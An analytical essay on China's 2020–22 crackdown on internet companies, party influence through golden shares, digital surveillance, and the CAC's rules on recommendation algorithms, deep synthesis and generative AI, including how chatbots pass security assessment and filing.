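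The campaign against large internet companies began with the halted listing and lasted until 2022. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for antitrust violations and began investigating the food-delivery company Meituan. On 4 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, ordered app stores to remove the app of the ride-hailing company Didi, which had recently listed in New York. A truck-logistics group and a recruitment site received similar orders, according to DW's *How China tries to tame its new business dragons* (2021). Meanwhile the founders of ByteDance and the online discounter Pinduoduo announced that they would step down. The government also introduced new rules on data and algorithms and suddenly restricted private tutoring, eliminating tens of thousands of jobs. The CAC closed the Didi case in July 2022 with a fine of just over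 8 billion yuan.

Grünberg testified while this was happening. He said the aim was "not to kill private enterprise per se" but to align it with the national interest as the party defines it. Asked why the party had acted against technology companies in particular, he first said that many of them had huge investment funds at their core, and that officials had begun to warn against the disorderly expansion of capital. He also thought the government wanted better privacy protection for consumers, with a "built in backdoor" for its own agencies.

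### Overdue regulation or political control?

Much of the campaign looks like regulation that any government might have introduced. Maximilian Mayer, a China scholar at Bonn University, told DW that the European Union was pursuing Amazon, Google, Facebook and Apple over their market power at the same time. Chinese platforms had grown for years under loose supervision and held vast amounts of personal data.

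Mayer also saw a political motive. The party had taken 100 years to gain 90 million members, while Tencent's messaging service had gained 1.2 billion active users in ten years and could follow them in real time. Victor Shih, a political economist at the University of California San Diego who testified alongside Grünberg, thought the leadership realised around 2018 that companies knew more about Chinese citizens than the party did. On this view, the antitrust charges were largely a means of regaining control. Shih added that a company in China has no recourse when the leadership turns against it.

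Yuen Yuen Ang, then at the University of Michigan, pointed out that this explanation doesn't account for the timing, since the party had always wanted control over companies and their data but waited until 2021. Ang argued that its priorities had changed. In 2015 it welcomed every kind of technology business, but after the trade war with the United States began in 2018 it wanted semiconductors, AI and advanced manufacturing, and it came to see the world's best shopping platform as a distraction. Ang also described the crackdown as selective, aimed at particular problems such as monopoly and labour rights.

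The way the campaign was conducted is hard to explain as regulation alone. Regulators worried only about Ant's loans could have tightened lending rules well before the week of its listing, and they didn't need a pledge of allegiance. But much of what the agencies objected to was a real problem, so a purely political explanation is also inadequate. Grünberg's reading fits both the manner and the content of the campaign better than either explanation. It also at least partly answers Ang's objection that a constant desire for control doesn't explain the timing, because worry about financial risk had been growing since 2015.

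But almost any action against a company would confirm his formula that regulation and control always come together, and the formula can't be used to predict which company will be targeted next. A better test, which none of the witnesses offered, would compare firms that broke the same rules but had different political standing.

After the campaign, routine supervision increased while spectacular punishments became rarer, which suggests that the campaign left behind a working system of oversight. Chinese regulators summon internet companies to formal "interviews" and warn them to correct their conduct. Von Carnap counts 8,608 of these interviews in 2022, 10,646 in 2023 and 11,159 in 2024. The totals don't show how many interviews were about consumer protection and how many were about politics.

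### A forecast about ownership

In 2021 Grünberg wrote that Beijing was unlikely to nationalise Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei, but would tolerate their dominance only if they actively aligned with its priorities. It has nationalised none of them, though this was a fairly safe prediction because Beijing valued their inventiveness, which state-owned enterprises often lack. It is less clear how much private ownership still protects them.

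The party gains influence over some technology companies through small shareholdings. In 2016 its newspaper, the *People's Daily*, acquired 1 percent of a Beijing internet firm and appointed a director with a veto over content. Such holdings, known as special management shares or golden shares, can carry the right to name a director, block certain decisions or censor material. Von Carnap lists confirmed cases at units of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, among others, but none at Huawei. A state internet fund often holds the shares, and the CAC typically exercises the rights. In written testimony in 2022, Grünberg expected "limited equity takeover" by state entities to become more common, although he was writing largely about indebted business groups at risk of collapse.

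A veto of this kind gives the party control over what hundreds of millions of people read and watch, but it falls far short of nationalisation because the company still manages its own products, staff and profits. The details are often secret and analysts believe there are few such shares, so it is hard to tell how often officials use these rights or whether they extend them to commercial decisions.

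By 2025 the leadership was courting entrepreneurs again. On 17 February Xi and three other members of the Politburo Standing Committee met business leaders from industries such as robotics and semiconductors. Jack Ma attended, after years on the margins. *Read the CCP's policy priorities*, a MERICS study (Davey 2025), attributes the change to a crisis of confidence in the private sector and to the state's shortage of money. Private investors can fund strategic industries that the government would otherwise have to pay for.

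The same motives lay behind the Private Economy Promotion Law, which the legislature's standing committee passed on 30 April 2025. It promises private firms fair competition, better access to finance and equal legal protection. It also tries to stop what Chinese commentators call "distant-water fishing", in which local authorities raise revenue by fining businesses excessively or confiscating their assets. Article V of the draft required private companies and their operators to uphold the party's leadership. The law may therefore protect an entrepreneur from a predatory local government, but it offers little defence against the central leadership, which was responsible for the crackdown of 2020 to 2022.

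In *Last year's Third Plenum tells us about the priorities*, written shortly before the legislature's annual session in March, Grünberg (2025) called the new support for private companies "expedient rather than ideological". Using an old Chinese metaphor in which the market is a bird and party control is its cage, he said the cages were becoming more restrictive. He also thought it was getting harder to tell state-owned and private enterprises apart. This qualifies his own forecast, because a promise not to nationalise means less as that distinction fades.

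Zenglein and Gunter's 2023 report describes looser control. They found that most private firms lay outside the areas Beijing considers strategic. Even in electric vehicles, which Beijing does consider strategic, the government subsidised the whole field generously and gave companies little direction. It tightened standards and withdrew support only after some companies had become commercially viable. The metaphor of a shrinking cage fits the big internet platforms much better than the carmakers.

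AI companies have so far had both state money and considerable freedom. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer that became world famous in early 2025, raised more than 50 billion yuan in June 2026. Investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (The Business Times, 2026). *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the deal strengthened Liang's control.

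Powerful state-backed institutions also invested in DeepSeek, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. That $16 billion is more than twice 50 billion yuan, so the two reports may not describe the same transaction. If the state investors accepted the partnership's terms, they made a large investment and got little say in the company, the opposite of a golden share. The party would still have the CAC and its other regulators, whose powers over DeepSeek do not depend on a shareholder vote.

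## Digital government and the rules for algorithms and generative AI

In his introduction to the 2021 volume *The CCP's Next Century*, Grünberg argued that digital tools improve public services, which wins support for the party, and also let officials watch people more closely. He thought the leadership regarded the pandemic as a successful test of these tools, and wrote that digitalization was creating "an unprecedented surveillance state".

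Grünberg wrote only a few paragraphs on the subject. Most of the evidence comes from *The CCP in 2021*, the volume's digital chapter, by Drinhausen and Lee. By 2021, the government had issued a digital social security card to more than 460 million people, which makes it easier for migrant workers to claim benefits away from home. Residents of Fuzhou could use one app to buy transport tickets, pay for a doctor's visit or start a business. The government wanted nobody to have to appear in person more than once.

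Agencies can only offer such services if they can identify each person and share records, and both abilities are also useful for control. Since late 2019 the government has been building linked databases on the behaviour of companies, organisations and individuals. Officials hope to use this kind of data to predict risks, including political ones. Train passengers must register under their real names, and cameras cover most public places. In Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects data on ethnic and religious minorities and flags behaviour that departs from official norms. Drinhausen and Lee say such technology has contributed to the detention of more than a million people since 2016.

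Grünberg's argument holds for identity checks and shared records, which help both migrant workers and the police, but not for every tool. The spyware that the authorities forced people in Xinjiang to install on their phones gives them no service.

Drinhausen and Lee also found that many surveillance systems were still barely automated and relied on police, party officials and neighbourhood workers to enter information. The Jamestown Foundation estimated that censorship cost about 6.6 billion dollars in 2020, and Drinhausen and Lee thought the state could make better use of its security money by addressing the causes of discontent. Automation has probably increased since then. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, finds that the party now uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to automate censorship and strengthen surveillance. These models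 could eventually do some of the work of the grid workers, whose wages strain local budgets.

### Three regulations from one agency

The party also wants to control what private companies' software shows the public. That task fell mainly to the CAC, which dates from 2014. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, describes it as "one organization with two nameplates", a party body that also has a government identity. This is the kind of merger Grünberg describes.

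The CAC regulated AI one application at a time. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese leaders then thought of AI mainly as a set of separate uses, such as speech recognition and surveillance cameras, and did not yet see the potential of generative models. Grünberg does not appear to have commented publicly on the regulations, but they are a good test of his general account, which predicts central direction, political duties over content, and some freedom for companies the party finds useful.

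The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. They apply to companies that use algorithms to select, rank, filter or generate information for internet users in mainland China, and to apps that assign jobs to workers. The rules, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), require companies to spread "positive energy", the party's phrase for uplifting content, and to promote mainstream values on front pages and lists of trending searches. Companies must let users turn recommendations off and delete the tags an app has attached to them. They may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonable prices, and must protect the pay and rest time of workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns.

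The rules forbid companies from manipulating trending lists to influence public opinion, but also require them to have staff intervene in those lists to promote official values, which in effect means steering opinion for the party.

All providers have these basic duties, but only services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization" must file with the government and undergo a security assessment. These terms can be read broadly, and the first batch of filings included apps that recommend parenting tips. The rules do not cover algorithms that provide no online information service, such as those the police use to match faces. Fines for some violations, including failure to file, run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. These amounts are trivial for a large platform, but officials can also make it suspend updates.

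The rules on deep synthesis took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the official term for using AI to create or alter text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), as translated in AGORA, apply to companies offering such services, their technical suppliers and their users. App stores must check that a service has made its filings. The provider must verify users' identities, review what they enter and what the system produces, and report illegal content. If a user edits someone's face or voice, the provider must prompt the user to get that person's consent.

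Every output must carry a technical mark. The provider must also add a conspicuous label if the output might mislead the public, as with a chatbot's text or a swapped face. Providers of services less likely to mislead only have to give users a way to add one.

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after regulators signed the deep synthesis rules. The CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other agencies in July. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives the English text. The measures apply to anyone who offers generated content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", use lawfully obtained training data, and take steps to prevent discrimination.

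Research and internal use are exempt if the public has no access to the service. A laboratory may therefore build a model that would fail the content tests, and a company may let its own staff use such a model. Foreign services that reach the Chinese public are not exempt, and the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against them.

### How a chatbot reaches the public

A company that wants to open a chatbot to everyone in China has to assess the model's security before regulators will accept its filing. In October 2023 a standards body published a draft list of tests for this assessment. According to Sheehan, objectionable material had to make up less than 4 percent of each training dataset, and more than 90 percent of the model's answers to prompts on sensitive subjects, including politics, ideology, race and gender, had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how many of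 these prompts the model could refuse to answer, so that a company couldn't pass by having its chatbot refuse them all. The 90 percent threshold leaves room for error because no company can control every answer. On a test of 1,000 prompts, a model could give 99 unacceptable answers and still pass.

The company then files with the algorithm registry, which went online the day the recommendation rules took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). The company lists the datasets it used, states whether they contain biometric or identity information, and uploads its own security assessment. The public can read a short, nontechnical description of the algorithm, but the CAC keeps the rest private because of concerns over trade secrets.

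Under the written rules, the filing is a simple record. The recommendation rules let a company file up to ten working days after it starts a service, and officials must accept complete documents within 30 working days. But Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance of generative AI filings until they were satisfied with the model's safety, which turned the filing into something close to a licence to launch. This gives officials more power than the written rules do, and companies have little way of knowing in advance what will satisfy them.

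It also requires more expertise from officials. The Wall Street Journal reported that at an earlier meeting, CAC staff understood so little of the technical detail that ByteDance's representatives had to rely on metaphors. The draft tests may help, because an official can check a percentage without understanding how the model works.

Once the chatbot is open, the company must display its filing number, label the output where the rules require it, and handle complaints. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model through further training and report the incident. Regulators can ask where the training data came from and how the company labelled it. The measures also make the company legally responsible as the producer of online content, including text that no editor has read.

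### Where the rules came from

The party's interest in editors goes back to a dispute over ByteDance's news app, Toutiao. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not push any values on its users. The *People's Daily* soon published a rebuttal. In April 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised. Sheehan concludes that the party objected mainly because an algorithm now decided what people read and no person could be held responsible for each choice, though the authorities also had real complaints about vulgar content and misleading medical advertisements.

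All three regulations contain political duties over content, which Grünberg's account explains well. In 2019 Xi called for "mainstream values to steer algorithms", according to China Observers' *How Xi Steers Algorithms for China's Online Ecosystem*.

His prediction of central direction fits these rules less well. Sheehan argues that Xi and other leaders set the general course but did not dictate the rules. In 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes (realistic fake images or sounds made with AI). The alliance brought in companies and academics, who worked on draft standards and pledges of self-discipline. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee listed both technologies among the subjects that needed regulation, which Sheehan considers a success for the CAC's lobbying.

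Grünberg and Brussee also describe ministries doing the research and drafting, so an active CAC does not contradict them. But in their account, the CCDR starts the process by setting its priorities. In this case, an agency promoted the issue and the party centre then adopted it.

Journalism also shaped some provisions. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of food-delivery workers, based partly on years of research by Chinese sociologists. It described how the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights, sometimes with fatal results. The article caused a public outcry, and less than a year later the CAC's draft rules included protections for these workers. Advisers who worked on the regulation told Sheehan that the article was the reason. Meituan later said that its system calculates four delivery times and uses the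 longest, but Sheehan doubts that working conditions have improved much.

Grünberg's three tools of party rule do not account for this. Mobilization runs from the party to the public, but here the public pushed officials to act. Officials were willing to respond to public anger but not to let workers organise. They still used control against the workers, and police often detained the leaders of delivery strikes.

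Companies also influenced the rules. Tencent's research institute proposed the term "deep synthesis" in May 2020 because it thought "deepfake" gave a useful technology a bad name. The CAC adopted the term, along with a much broader definition that included AI-written text. Tencent may therefore have helped extend the rules to more of its own products, although Sheehan could not establish how the term reached the drafters.

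Other ministries also added their concerns. The final recommendation rules ban the use of algorithms for monopolistic practices, which the draft did not. Sheehan thinks the antitrust regulator probably asked for the ban when it became a co-signatory. The older theory of bargaining among ministries, which Grünberg examined in his 2017 study of the energy administration, explains this addition better than top-level design does.

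The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to draft parts of it. During work on the recommendation rules, one expert pointed to New York City's public directory of the algorithms its agencies use, a possible model for the registry. Chinese officials call this way of working with companies and other outside groups "collaborative governance". Grünberg's closest work on the subject is *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (Grünberg and Stec, 2024), which explains the requirements Beijing places on think tanks and the different roles they play. Its picture of experts working within limits set by the party is compatible with Sheehan's, but Sheehan shows how much those experts can change. His evidence is limited because most of the drafting took place in private and advisers have reason to overstate their importance.

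### What the regulators gave up

The April 2023 draft measures on generative AI required both training data and output to be "true and accurate". In an earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), Sheehan called this a potentially insurmountable hurdle because chatbots regularly get facts wrong. The final measures only require providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, attributes this change to criticism of the draft. Regulators also dropped a ban on profiling users, a requirement to verify their identities, and a three-month deadline for corrective measures, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023). Quartz's *China is already softening its strict stance on AI* adds that regulators removed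 fines of up to 100,000 yuan.

Some of these concessions were smaller than they looked. The deep synthesis rules already covered question-and-answer software and required identity checks, so chatbot companies still had to verify their users. The fines were too low to matter to a large company, and the final text still lets regulators suspend a service or impose penalties under other laws. Dropping the requirement to guarantee accuracy was a real concession, because few companies could have lawfully offered a chatbot under it.

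Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) attributes the looser text to China's need to compete for leadership in AI. The privacy think tank FPF finds that comments from outside the government appear to have influenced the changes. Both explanations could be true, since companies' objections have more influence when the leadership needs their products.

This agrees with Grünberg's view that the party gives useful companies room. But it is weak evidence for that view, because he does not say how much room they should get, and a stricter final text would have fit his emphasis on control just as well. The choice of concessions is better evidence, because regulators relaxed a technical demand that companies could not meet but kept the requirements on security assessment and socialist values. Mimi Zou and Lu Zhang, who study the measures, likewise find that the rules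 focus primarily on the safety and security of information content.

### Later rules and models abroad

The government has continued to add rules on particular subjects. Its later measures on labelling AI-made content use the same filing requirement as the 2021 recommendation rules, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners' summary, *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*. On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and other departments released trial measures on AI ethics reviews, which b2fxxx's blog post *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) reproduces in machine translation. MOST had issued the general ethics review procedures in 2023, so the industry ministry's leading role fits the wider transfer of work away from MOST. It also means the CAC is not the only agency writing important AI rules.

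Beijing's aims have changed less than the list of agencies involved. The introduction to an interview published by the Swedish research institute ISDP (2026) describes a "dual ambition" to speed up innovation while keeping political stability and party control. It adds that China is trying to shape AI governance abroad through its Global AI Governance Initiative and international standards bodies.

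Chinese models may also spread the party's content controls without diplomacy. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence*, which examines the Qwen and Kimi models among others, warns that China could export information control along with its AI. The 2023 measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, but a company may train one model to pass the tests at home and then release it for anyone to download. Users abroad would get any political bias the model had learned in training, but not the filters that the company runs separately on its Chinese service. The effect therefore depends on how much of the censorship is in the model itself.
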